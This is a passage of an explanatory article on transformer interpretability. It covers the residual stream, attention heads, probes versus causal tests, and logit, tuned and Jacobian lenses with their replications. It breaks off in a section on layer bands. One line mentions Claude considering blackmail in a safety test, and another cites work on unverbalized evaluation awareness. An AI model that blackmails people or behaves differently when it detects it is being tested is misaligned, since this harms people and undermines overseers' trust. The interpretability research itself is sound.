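# Semantic meaning in a transformer's final layers, and why early attention heads may not correspond to concepts

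## The residual stream, attention heads and what it means to hold meaning

A transformer is the neural network behind nearly all current language models and many image models. It takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. After the last layer, it scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still study, has twelve layers, and GPT-3 has 96. The early layers are the first third of the stack, the middle layers are the second third, and the late layers are the last third. The final layers are the last few before the output.

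Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what happens inside a transformer's stack of layers. Two of its questions are often conflated. The first is whether the vector near the end of the stack still carries information about what the text means, or only a prediction of the next word. The second is about attention heads, small units inside each layer that fetch information from earlier in the text. Is it ever right to call an early head "the colour head", meaning the place where the model stores colour? Both questions are vague until "carry" and "store" are defined, which requires some technical concepts.

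### A running sum

At each token position the model keeps one vector, the residual stream. It starts out as the token's embedding, a row from a learned table. Every layer then adds to it twice. The attention heads add what they fetch from this position and earlier ones, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) adds the result of a computation on this position alone. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, built their account of the transformer on these additions, and much of the field has followed them. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the whole network out as one sum. With $L$ layers and $H$ heads per layer, the stream at the last position $n$ ends up as

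$$x_n^{L} \;=\; x_n^{0} \;+\; \sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathrm{head}_n^{l,h} \;+\; \sum_{l=1}^{L}\mathrm{MLP}_n^{l}$$

where $x_n^0$ is the embedding. A fixed matrix, the unembedding, then reads this vector. It has one column $u_w$ for each vocabulary token $w$, and the token's score, its logit, is the dot product

$$\mathrm{logit}(w) = x_n^{L}\cdot u_w .$$

The dot product of a vector with a sum equals the sum of its dot products with each term, so every head and every MLP makes its own additive contribution to the score of "yellow". Anyone with the weights and activations can compute each contribution.

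Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream a communication channel because it does no processing of its own. Information that a layer writes to the stream stays there unless a later component removes it by writing its negative, and they found hints that a few attention heads and MLP neurons do this. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Halfway through a 50-layer model, about 100 times as many neurons have already written to the stream as it has dimensions, so we shouldn't expect each dimension to have a single meaning.

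The equation leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales the vector before each component reads the stream and again before the unembedding. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat this as harmless for most purposes because, for a fixed input, it is close to a linear map with one scaling factor, which reweights the shares. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) gives an exact version that divides each share by the size of the final vector. That size depends on all the terms, so deleting one component also slightly rescales the rest.

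Most of these shares cancel, so a list of them does not yet explain a prediction. In eighteen models, Oskin found that the shares pushing against the predicted token added up to a median of seven times the net push towards it. Counting by absolute size suggests that a single prediction rests on somewhere between three thousand and two hundred thousand components, where a component is one MLP unit or one channel of a head. Measuring the shares against the net push instead gives dozens. In his main model, which has the architecture of GPT-2 small, 53 components carried ninety per cent of a prediction, and eight were enough to produce it with every other component at that position set to zero. Those eight still relied on everything the model had already computed at the other positions, so they are far from the whole computation. Even so, the result suggests that the size of a component's output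 is not a reliable measure of its importance.

Some new models also depart from the plain sum. *Depth Memory* (2026) describes Attention Residuals, a 2026 design in which each layer's input is a weighted average of the embedding and the earlier layers' outputs, with learned weights. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes an 80-billion-parameter model with a coarser variant, which sums outputs within groups of four transformer layers and applies the weights between groups. Hyper-connections, the subject of *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), replace the single stream with several parallel streams that mix as they pass through the layers. Most interpretability methods assume a single stream, so their findings may not hold for these designs and need to be retested.

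### What one attention head computes

A head at position $i$ looks at the streams of all positions $j$ up to and including $i$. Leaving out the layer and head labels, it computes

$$s_{ij}=\frac{(x_i W_Q)\cdot(x_j W_K)}{\sqrt{d_h}},\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k\le i}e^{s_{ik}}},\qquad \mathrm{head}_i=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,x_j W_V W_O .$$

The matrix $W_Q$ turns the current stream into a query, and $W_K$ turns each candidate stream into a key. Their dot product, divided by the square root of the head's width $d_h$, is a matching score. The softmax in the middle formula turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. $W_V$ extracts a value from each stream, the head averages the values using those weights, and $W_O$ maps the result back into the stream at position $i$. The product $W_Q W_K^\top$ is the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. The product $W_V W_O$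 is the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from there and writes to the stream.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) gives a hypothetical example. In "A scared, winged creature", an attention head at "creature" might have a query that matches the keys of adjectives. The head would then give "scared" and "winged" high weights and add their content to the residual stream at "creature", making verbs like "fly" more likely relative to verbs like "stroll".

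An attention head computes where to attend separately from what to copy. Elhage and colleagues found in very small models that if a head makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at", it must also make "bay" more likely after "keep … in" and "mind" more likely after "keep … at". This happens because one part of the head links "keep" to the current word, another links "keep" to the next word, and no part combines all three words. A typical head also works in only 64 or 128 dimensions of the much wider residual stream.

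The formulas also show that little of the content a head moves is its own. The vector $x_j$ that it copies from already contains whatever earlier components wrote there, and the head applies one fixed linear map to it, so the same head moves different information when the stream is different. Because the stream accumulates what each component writes, it is the first place to look for "yellow" while the model runs. However, Beckmann and Queloz point out that the value and output maps are also learned weights and can add associated facts to the information being moved, although the much larger MLPs add most of these facts. The formulas alone therefore do not rule out a head that stores something about colour.

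### Direct and indirect effects

A component can change the prediction directly or through its effect on later components. Its direct effect on token $w$ is its own share of the logit, $\mathrm{head}_n\cdot u_w$, and researchers call this calculation direct logit attribution. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) extends it by splitting a head's direct effect by source position, which is possible because a head's output is a weighted sum over positions. For example, a head's push towards "yellow" can be split into the part that came from "banana" and the part that came from "ripe".

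The indirect effect is everything the component changes by way of later components. Ferrando and colleagues show both routes in a one-layer model, where the head's output enters the logits once by itself and a second time inside the MLP that reads it:

$$\mathrm{logits}=\mathrm{head}\,W_U+\mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{head}+x)\,W_U+x\,W_U .$$

With more layers, the second route branches many times. The model predicts the next word by applying the unembedding to the last position only, so anything a head writes at an earlier position has zero direct effect on that prediction. It can affect the prediction only if later heads read it. An early head with no visible share in the logits may therefore still contribute a good deal to the prediction, depending on what later components do with its output.

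### Features and circuits

A feature is a direction in the residual stream that stands for one property of the input or of the coming output. If the stream's vector has a large component along that direction, the model is representing the property as present. A semantic feature tracks what the text or image is about (fruit, the colour yellow, a legal dispute) rather than its position, spelling or formatting. The idea that models encode properties as directions is a working hypothesis. Barez and colleagues list counterexamples, such as features spread over several interacting subspaces, and regard the idea as an approximation that holds in some settings. Models also seem to represent more features than the stream has dimensions by using directions that are nearly, but not exactly, at right angles to each other, so measuring one feature also picks up a little of others.

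Beckmann and Queloz argue that a feature should count as a representation only if it plays a causal role in the model's behaviour. Their example is a direction that Anthropic researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet and named after the Golden Gate Bridge. It responded to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in many languages, and reached its strongest values only for that bridge. A sceptic can still answer that any system that compresses text well will contain such correlates, whether or not it uses them. The researchers got evidence of a causal role by forcing the feature to ten times its normal maximum, after which the model generated text identifying itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

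A circuit is a set of components that together carry out a computation, each reading what earlier ones wrote. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains only 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the behaviour it is meant to account for, and that it is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once.

### Three senses of holding a concept

"This part of the network holds the concept" can mean that a probe can decode the concept there, that later components use it, or that the activations line up with output words, and each of these claims has its own test.

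A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains to predict a property ("is this fruit yellow?") from internal activations. Its main weakness is that it can detect information that later layers may not use. The probe may also have learned the answer itself, by memorising a label for each word. The remedy, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) recounts, is a control task that gives each word type a random label. The probe's accuracy on the real property is informative mainly to the extent that it exceeds its accuracy on the control task.

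To find out whether a model uses a component, researchers have to intervene on it. In an ablation, they remove the component's output by setting it to zero or to an average, then measure how the prediction changes. They can also ablate a single direction, such as one found by a probe. Ferrando and colleagues warn that zeroing can push the network into states it never reaches in normal use, so a worse prediction may be due to the unusual state. Ablation can also understate a component's importance, which is at least as troublesome here. Other components sometimes compensate for the missing one, so a small effect is weak evidence that the component normally contributes little.

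Activation patching replaces an activation from one run of a model with the corresponding activation from another run. Suppose the model completes "The ripe banana is" with "yellow", and is then run on "The ripe cherry is". If copying one vector from the cherry run into the banana run changes the answer to "red", that vector carried something the rest of the network uses. Patching detects only what differs between the two runs, so the result depends on the choice of the second run. The cherry run tests for the identity of the fruit. Testing for ripeness would require a prompt such as "The rotten banana is", and the two experiments may well identify different vectors.

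The last test is whether an intermediate vector, treated as if it were the final one, gives "yellow" a high score through the unembedding. Lens methods refine this idea. A failure in the early and middle layers proves little, because the stream there is mostly not in the coordinates that the unembedding uses. According to Oskin, it reaches those coordinates in the last few layers.

The banana sentence shows how the verdicts can differ. Suppose, in a simple invented example, that an MLP in a middle layer adds a direction for the colour yellow at "banana". A few layers later, a head at "is" attends to "banana" and copies that direction to "is". Near the end, an MLP at "is" converts it into a vector along the unembedding column for "yellow".

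Just after the first step, a probe finds the colour in the vector at "banana", and patching in the vector from the cherry run changes the answer, so the layer passes the tests for decoding and use. But the unembedding of the same vector may well give "peel" or "bread", since the model is predicting the word after "banana" at that position. Ten layers later, the probe still works at "banana" because nothing has erased the direction. The patch no longer has an effect, because the head at "is" has already copied the colour and no later component reads the colour from that position. In the last layer, the unembedding at "is" ranks "yellow" highest.

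Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches between what a probe can decode from a network's activations and what affects its answer. They trained a twelve-layer vision transformer to count the objects in simple synthetic images, then probed and patched it layer by layer. In the final layers, a probe could decode the total count from an image patch containing an object with over 90 per cent accuracy, yet swapping that patch's activation left the answer unchanged. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count from object patches poorly, but moving one object's activation from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from one to two, although that object was the same in both images. The summary token, which is used to produce the answer, encoded the count well by the middle layers but became decisive only in the final ones.

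This experiment used one small model and toy images, and in scenes with three or four objects the swaps sometimes moved the count only part of the way. The final-layer result is also less surprising than it sounds, because once the last attention layer has read the object patches, nothing in them can affect the answer. But a language model has the same bottleneck at its last position, so if a probe reads some other position late in the network, a high score is only weak evidence that the model uses the information the probe finds.

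*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports similar evidence from a full-size language model, Google's nine-billion-parameter Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The study examined a probe for truthfulness, using a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network, to break the model's activations into features. The features that best matched the probe's direction overlapped by only about 12 per cent with those that drove the model's output. Ablating features shared by the probe and the model flipped up to 27 per cent of the model's outputs, compared with 6 per cent for an equally large set that mattered only to the probe and 1 per cent for a random set. A probe is therefore better than guessing at identifying what a model uses, but not accurate enough to replace intervention.

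### Why the two questions have separate answers

The question about the late layers concerns the state of the residual stream, which is the sum of everything written to it up to a given depth. A late vector can carry meaning that an early layer wrote and nothing has since removed, so finding meaning there does not identify the component that wrote it. The banana sentence is a poor test because the concept and the next word are the same. A probe that finds "yellow" at "is" in the last layer could be detecting either the banana's colour or the predicted next word. A better sentence would be "A ripe banana has the same colour as a", where the model needs yellow to predict "lemon". If yellow can still be decoded at the last position in the late layers, and patching it changes the answer, the stream there holds something besides the predicted next word.

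What an early head contributes to the sum, and how later components use it, doesn't depend on whether the late layers hold meaning. A model might keep rich meaning through its final layer even if its early heads only copy neighbouring words. An early head might also handle only colour in a model whose last vector encodes just a prediction of the next token. Evidence for such a head would have to show that ablating it hurts answers about colour and has little effect on other behaviours. Barez and colleagues propose measuring this as specificity, the effect of an intervention on the target behaviour as a fraction of its effects on that behaviour and a set of control behaviours. A head that every sentence with an adjective depends on would score low, because removing it would damage many other answers as well as those about colour.

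## Reading a layer's state as words

Researchers can use a probe or a lens to read the residual stream late in a network. A probe tests for one property at a time, and somebody has to choose the property and label the examples. A lens requires neither step, and turns the vector at an intermediate layer into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens roughly describe the vector. The three best-known lenses differ in how they handle the remaining layers. The logit lens skips them, the tuned lens replaces them with a learned correction, and the Jacobian lens replaces them with their average effect on a small change in the vector.

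### The logit lens

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, took GPT-2's output step and applied it to the states between the layers. With $x^{\ell}$ for the state after layer $\ell$ and $u_w$ for the unembedding column of token $w$, the score is

$$\mathrm{score}_\ell(w)=\mathrm{norm}(x^{\ell})\cdot u_w ,$$

where norm is the model's final layer normalisation. Because the stream is a running sum, this amounts to setting everything the later layers add to zero. The result is trustworthy only if layer $\ell$ already uses the coordinates that the unembedding expects.

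A toy model with three dimensions shows what happens when it doesn't. Let the vocabulary be "yellow", "fruit" and "the", with unembedding columns $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, and leave out normalisation. A final state of $(2,1,0)$ gives the three tokens scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the softmax gives

$$\frac{e^{2}}{e^{2}+e+1}\approx 0.67,\qquad \frac{e}{e^{2}+e+1}\approx 0.24,\qquad \frac{1}{e^{2}+e+1}\approx 0.09 .$$

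Now suppose that an earlier layer holds the same content with the first two coordinates swapped, as $(1,2,0)$, and that later layers swap them back by adding $(1,-1,0)$. At the earlier layer the logit lens gives "fruit" 0.67 and "yellow" 0.24. The state has lost nothing, but the lens misreads it. A lens that first multiplies the state by the swap matrix

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\1&0&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad P\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

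gives "yellow" 0.67 again. The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens are two ways of finding $P$ when nobody knows it in advance.

nostalgebraist raised the same worry in a thought experiment. Each layer could rotate the previous layer's vector before doing anything else, which would preserve all the information and make the lens useless. Two facts about transformers work against this. Each layer adds to the stream, so leaving the coordinates alone is the easiest thing to learn, and the usual penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones. In the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, the top tokens often moved from nonsense or loosely suitable words to something near the final prediction by the middle of the stack. After "an aut", for example, some layers favoured "oreceptor" before the model settled on "oregressive".

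An example in *interpreting GPT* shows how much the lens can miss. The prompt included the phrase "when people say plasma", then repeated it but ended just before the second "plasma". GPT-2 completed the phrase correctly, but "plasma" became the lens's top prediction only in the very last layers. The model must have stored the word somewhere until then. An attention head in a late layer that copies the word from the earlier position would produce this pattern, because the lens at the last position doesn't show what other positions hold.

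The logit lens often fails on other models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top guess for the next token was often just the input token in more than half of the layers. In GPT-2, by contrast, the input token nearly always dropped out of the top guesses after the first layer.

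Belrose and colleagues also measured a systematic bias in the lens. They compared each token's average probability under the lens with its average probability in the model's real output. If the lens were unbiased, the two averages would match. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, they differed by about 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) in most layers. By comparison, the outputs of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model and its 12-billion-parameter relative differ by 0.0068 bits. A good part of the change in top tokens between layers therefore comes from the lens's fixed bias toward certain tokens, rather than from the model gradually settling on a prediction.

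### The tuned lens

The tuned lens adds a correction for each layer, a matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant vector $b_\ell$:

$$\mathrm{score}_\ell(w)=\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell x^{\ell}+b_\ell)\cdot u_w .$$

The vector $b_\ell$ stands in for what the later layers add on average, and $A_\ell$ translates from one layer's coordinates to the last layer's. Belrose and colleagues leave the model itself frozen and train the two so that the lens's distribution $q_\ell$ comes as close as possible to the model's final distribution $p$, by minimising the average of

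$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_\ell)=\sum_w p(w)\log\frac{p(w)}{q_\ell(w)} .$$

In the toy model, training on enough examples would recover the swap matrix. On real models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted the output much better than the logit lens, with far less bias. It also passed a causal check in which Belrose and colleagues ablated the directions in the model that most influenced the lens's output, which disproportionately damaged the model's own predictions.

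However, the tuned lens may report things that a state does not contain, because it is trained to predict the final output from that state. Suppose that an early state in the toy model is $(0,1,0)$, for "fruit", and that a later head adds $(2,0,0)$ by copying "yellow" from another position. If the two always occur together in the training texts, the final state after $(0,1,0)$ is always $(2,1,0)$. The tuned lens will learn that conversion and give "yellow" a probability of 0.67 at the early layer, before the later head has copied the colour to that position.

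Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, saw something like this in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a prompt that the model answers with "red" by first identifying Mars, the tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38 per cent of the way through the network, and "Mars" appeared only lower in the list. In roughly the first third of the layers, the tuned lens's whole advantage over the logit lens came from the constant $b_\ell$, and without it the two gave nearly identical readouts. Because $b_\ell$ is the same for every input, the improvement at those depths carried no information about the particular input.

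### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues built their own lens from the model's response to small changes. They take the state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and ask how a tiny nudge to it would shift the final-layer state at that position and at every later one. To a first approximation the shift is linear in the nudge, and the matrix that describes it is a Jacobian, a table of partial derivatives. Averaging over positions and prompts gives one matrix per layer:

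$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial x^{L}_{t'}}{\partial x^{\ell}_{t}}\right],\qquad \mathrm{score}_\ell(w)=\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell x^{\ell})\cdot u_w .$$

Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens. The average covers a thousand 128-token passages of text similar to the model's training data. In practice, Gurnee and colleagues measured the shift one layer before the end, because including the last layer sometimes added noise. They suspect the last layer mostly calibrates next-token probabilities and holds less semantic content.

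Unlike the tuned lens, the formula includes later positions, so a high score for "spider" means that the state makes the model more likely to produce "spider" now or later. It also measures what the state causes, whereas the tuned lens measures what the state predicts. In the toy model with swapped coordinates, the later layers perform the swap, whose derivative is the swap matrix $P$, so the Jacobian lens gets $P$ without any training. In the example with the copying head, a small change to the early state doesn't alter what the head copies from elsewhere, assuming that it doesn't change where the head attends. The Jacobian is then the identity, and the lens gives "fruit" 0.58 and the other two tokens 0.21 each, which is a fair description of $(0,1,0)$.

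Averaging separates a state's general tendency to produce a word from its use in one particular sentence, but it loses precision. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) alters how gradients pass through the network so that the Jacobian for a single input reproduces the model's output almost exactly, in models of up to 70 billion parameters. This Jacobian has to be recomputed for each new input sequence. The averaged matrix depends only on the model checkpoint, as *U-Space* (2026) notes, so researchers can compute it once and use it on any task.

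The Hugging Face article *J-Space* (2026) compares the logit lens and the Jacobian lens on Google's Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", so the model must identify the animal as a spider before it can mention eight legs. In the lower layers, the logit lens gave ordinary continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appeared after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to 24. Body parts such as "legs" and "claws" replaced it at layer 25.

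To compare the lenses, Gurnee and colleagues wrote six sets of prompts, each requiring a known intermediate concept that appears neither in the prompt nor as the next word. They counted how often the concept appeared among each lens's top tokens at any layer. The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for multi-step facts and associations, and large for multilingual prompts, arithmetic, rhymes and misspelled words. The tuned lens almost never recovered the concept in the association and rhyme sets, where the token after the tested position was a full stop or a line break. On the multi-step facts, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate concept changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the other lenses' directions.

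The ranking reverses when the task is to predict the next token. The tuned lens does best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens comes last, behind even the uncorrected logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as an advantage, which is reasonable if the goal is to learn what a state contains. But all six of their prompt sets contain a hidden concept, so the comparison measures how often a lens finds a concept that is present. It doesn't measure how often a lens shows a suggestive word that plays no part in the computation.

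### What readable and unreadable words show

Every lens that reads states through the unembedding is biased toward the last layers. A language model's training loss depends on the dot products between its final state and the unembedding columns, so training adjusts the weights until the final state lines up with those columns. Training does not require this of earlier layers, which can use any coordinates that later layers can convert.

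Any working model will therefore have readable words in its last layer, even one that has learned only which word tends to follow which. Given "ripe", such a model might have a final state that reads "banana, fruit, tomatoes" without representing anything about ripeness. The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens don't help here, because there are no later layers for them to correct for. In the final few layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, all three lenses converged on the model's next token. Only a prompt like the banana-and-lemon sentence can show that a late state also holds something more abstract.

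A layer's state can also mislead by carrying a property that the readout doesn't name. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with a linear probe for past tense, from which they had removed any overlap with the Jacobian lens's most active directions. Real past-tense sentences moved the probe by six standard deviations, while the word "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking. In a related test, the model read a passage with British spelling and continued it with "colour", yet the name of the dialect barely appeared in the readout unless the question asked for it. The model used the dialect in either case, but the question affected whether it was ready to output the dialect's name.

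Even a perfectly legible lens readout covers only a small part of the state. The best approximation of a state using up to 25 of the Jacobian lens's token directions accounted for at most ten per cent of the variation in the model's activations. That small part has a large effect on what the model reports. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of an item from a category and name it, then swapped the vector for the chosen item with the vector for another. When they used the lens's own directions, the new item reached the model's top five answers in 88 per cent of trials. They also built vectors from the model's activations and split them into the component that the lens can express and the remainder. Swapping only the first component gave a rate of 59 per cent. Swapping only the remainder gave 5 per cent, although it held about 93 per cent of the variation. The Jacobian lens seems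 to be a good guide to what a model can put into words, but it can miss grammar, formatting and whatever else a model uses without naming, so an empty readout doesn't show that these are absent.

The early layers are the hardest to read as words. The Jacobian lens gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know whether these layers contain nothing expressible in words yet, or whether the average over so many remaining layers is too crude to recover what is there.

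### Limits of the Jacobian lens

The vocabulary restricts what the lens can name. It has one direction per token, and many concepts take several tokens to write. When Claude considered blackmail in a safety test, the lens displayed the fragment "black", and for photosynthesis it displayed "phot". Gurnee and colleagues tried a remedy that they call the template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words $w$, they had Claude write passages that lead up to the word and averaged the model's states at the point just before it. The direction for the word is then

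$$t_w=(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w-\mu),$$

where $\mu_w$ is the average state for that word, $\mu$ the average over all the passages, $\Sigma$ the covariance of the states, and $\lambda$ a small constant that keeps the inversion stable. The template lens found "blackmail" and "photosynthesis" as whole words. Replacing the Tchaikovsky direction with the Beethoven direction changed the model's answer about the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer from Russian to German, which the directions for the names' first tokens could not do. But the template lens learns from correlations, as the tuned lens does, and it sometimes skips ahead to the answer in the same way. A more expensive extension produces whole phrases, and belongs with the methods that describe activations in free text.

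A list of words also leaves out how the words relate. It can include "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing that the spider has eight legs. The list can also be longer than the number of concepts. About 25 directions are active at a time in the middle of the network, but *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by the neuroscientists Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), points out that many of them are facets of the same object or scene. In later analyses, the estimate was about six coherent ideas.

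The lens also has a mathematical limit, because a derivative describes only very small changes and averaging can cancel effects that are large in every case. For example, if the later layers respond to the square of some coordinate $a$, the derivative is $2a$. When the positive and negative values of $a$ average to zero, so does the derivative, and the lens displays nothing, even though doubling $a$ would change the output a great deal. This example is artificial, but attention and MLPs are both nonlinear, and nobody has measured how much the averaging hides in practice.

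Some readouts make no sense, and Gurnee and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was noise, a missing vocabulary item or their own failure to recognise the content. A reader may also find a fitting word by chance when there are dozens of layers, hundreds of positions and ten tokens at each. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), which tests whether the lens can predict a model's behaviour, guards against this by fixing the range of layers before looking at the behavioural labels.

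### Outside reviews and replications

Anthropic asked Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, for a public review, published as *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (Nanda, 2026). Nanda accepts that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory and that the Jacobian lens reads it better than the logit lens. He expects the lens to miss concepts and to produce many false positives. He sees it as a way to generate hypotheses about odd model behaviour, which other methods then have to confirm.

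Nanda's review also offers a less flattering explanation of the lens's success. In Anthropic's tests, versions of the Jacobian lens that count only effects on the present token did just slightly better than the logit lens, so most of the measured gain comes from counting effects on later tokens. If that is right, the improvement comes less from correcting coordinates, as in the toy example, than from measuring what the model might say at some point instead of what it will say next. Nanda adds that, according to the Anthropic researchers, even the present-token version looks better in earlier layers, and that their tests may not capture this.

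With Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, Nanda rebuilt the lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba, using 25 passages instead of Anthropic's thousand. Anthropic's tests suggest this is enough, since a lens built from ten passages beat both older ones. The multilingual and misspelling results replicated, and swapping the model's chosen item for another had a weak effect in the expected direction. The rhyme and arithmetic results did not replicate, which Nanda attributes to possible errors on his side or to a weaker model. For multi-step facts, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept in every comparison. He suspects his questions were too easy, because "France" and "Paris" have related directions, so a prompt about France's capital may not require two separate steps.

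What the readout shows depends heavily on the model's vocabulary, and an unplanned finding in Qwen illustrates this. Qwen's tokeniser has single tokens for some Chinese phrases, including one for "what does it mean". Nanda's group found this token and three similar ones near the top of the readout on ambiguous sentences, puns and crossword clues. When they pushed the state away from these tokens, the model was more likely to miss the joke. An English-centred model may well represent the same thing, but no single token in its vocabulary would show it.

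*JLence*, an independent reimplementation, covers four smaller models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families. Its clearest result comes from a prompt asking for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the Jacobian lens ranked "Paris" between 11th and 61st by layers 8 to 10. The logit lens ranked it below 50,000th in the middle layers and detected it only around layer 22. Nanda's caution about related directions applies here too, because a general association with France could raise the rank of "Paris" before the model has identified the question as one about a capital.

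The interventions in *JLence* had more mixed results. Replacing the direction for "France" with the one for "China" changed the capital, language, continent and currency that the models gave for France. In Qwen2.5-7B, the same edit didn't change the answer to a question about Germany, but in Gemma-2-9B it made the model answer "Beijing" for Germany's capital, with a probability of 0.72. In Gemma-2-9B, the direction that the lens labels "France" evidently stood for something closer to "European country", so the label was only approximate.

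*JLence* also failed to reproduce the finding that the lens's directions matter much more for deliberate reasoning than for routine language. Removing 40 of them from the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B lowered its multi-step reasoning score by 36 per cent, but removing a random set of the same size lowered it by 32 per cent. The project's explanation, which is plausible but untested, is that the effect requires larger models and Anthropic's more exact way of choosing the directions. More lenses are now available for testing this. Neuronpedia, a site that hosts interpretability tools, added lenses for ten more open models within days of the release. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides lenses for Qwen and Gemma models of up to 122 billion parameters, each paired with a variant that computes the gradients differently.

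The most negative result is in *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, written by a self-described beginner. The Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 tested layers of GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The implementation passed sensible checks, including that an identity matrix reproduces the logit lens exactly. But the test scored the lenses on predicting the next token or one of the five after that, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. Anthropic had already reported that its Jacobian lens is the worst of the three at predicting the next token. The GPT-2 experiment confirms that the lens predicts upcoming tokens poorly, but it doesn't test whether the lens finds hidden intermediate concepts. The paper also contains a useful warning that a lens favouring commas, spaces and other common tokens can rank well without having extracted anything from the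 state.

In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness*, an essay in The Intrinsic Perspective, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel objects that the approach is circular. The Jacobian lens defines a state's content by its influence on words, so he finds it unsurprising that this content is available for verbal report. He notes that the much simpler logit lens already captures much of the same structure, and that an outside analysis of open models shows no sharp division of the layers like the one Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Hoel mainly targets the comparison with human consciousness, but the circularity also affects the more modest use of the lens to read a layer's state, because the method is partly responsible for the finding that the state contains words. Interventions provide better evidence when the method doesn't determine their outcome in advance.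 For example, replacing "spider" with "ant" in Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the answer from eight to six. Replications on open models have only partly reproduced results of this kind.

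## From concepts to the next word in the last layers

In the final few layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, every lens shows the token that the model is about to produce. A little earlier, the Jacobian lens often shows other tokens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives an example with the prompt "Count to five and introspect deeply". The model only counted to five, but at middle depths the readout included "halfway" and "done" as the count went on, and "thoughts", "AI", "claude" and "consciousness" ranked near the top. In the last few layers, the next token of the answer replaced these words.

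In another prompt, the model was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", after the fragment "ook", the top word was "orange" across a range of layers. In the final layers it was "edly", the rest of the word. "Orange" is unrelated to the next token, so this example avoids the problem with the banana sentence.

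Examples like these leave open where the change happens, how abrupt it is and whether other models do the same.

### Three bands in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Gurnee and colleagues give depth as a percentage, from L0 to L100, and measured 25 evenly spaced layers. Up to about L38, the readouts are mostly noise. From L38 to about L92, they contain abstract content, and the researchers call this band the workspace, after a theory of consciousness from neuroscience. In the short band after L92, the readouts track the next token, and the researchers call this band "motor", by analogy with the brain's commands to the muscles. The workspace therefore covers the middle layers and all the late layers except the final ones.

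Several statistics support this division. One compares the lens's own vectors between layers. For each layer, a table can record how similar each token's vector is to every other's. "Orange" might be close to "lemon" and far from "treaty". Centred kernel alignment (CKA) scores how well the tables for two layers, $K_\ell$ and $K_m$, agree:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(\ell,m)=\frac{\langle \tilde K_\ell,\tilde K_m\rangle}{\lVert\tilde K_\ell\rVert\,\lVert\tilde K_m\rVert}.$$

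The tilde marks a table whose row and column averages have been subtracted, and the inner product multiplies the two tables entry by entry and sums the results. A score of 1 means that the tokens are arranged the same way in both layers, even if all the vectors are rotated in one of them. The scores for all pairs of layers divide the network into three blocks: roughly the first third, a long middle block and a small late one.

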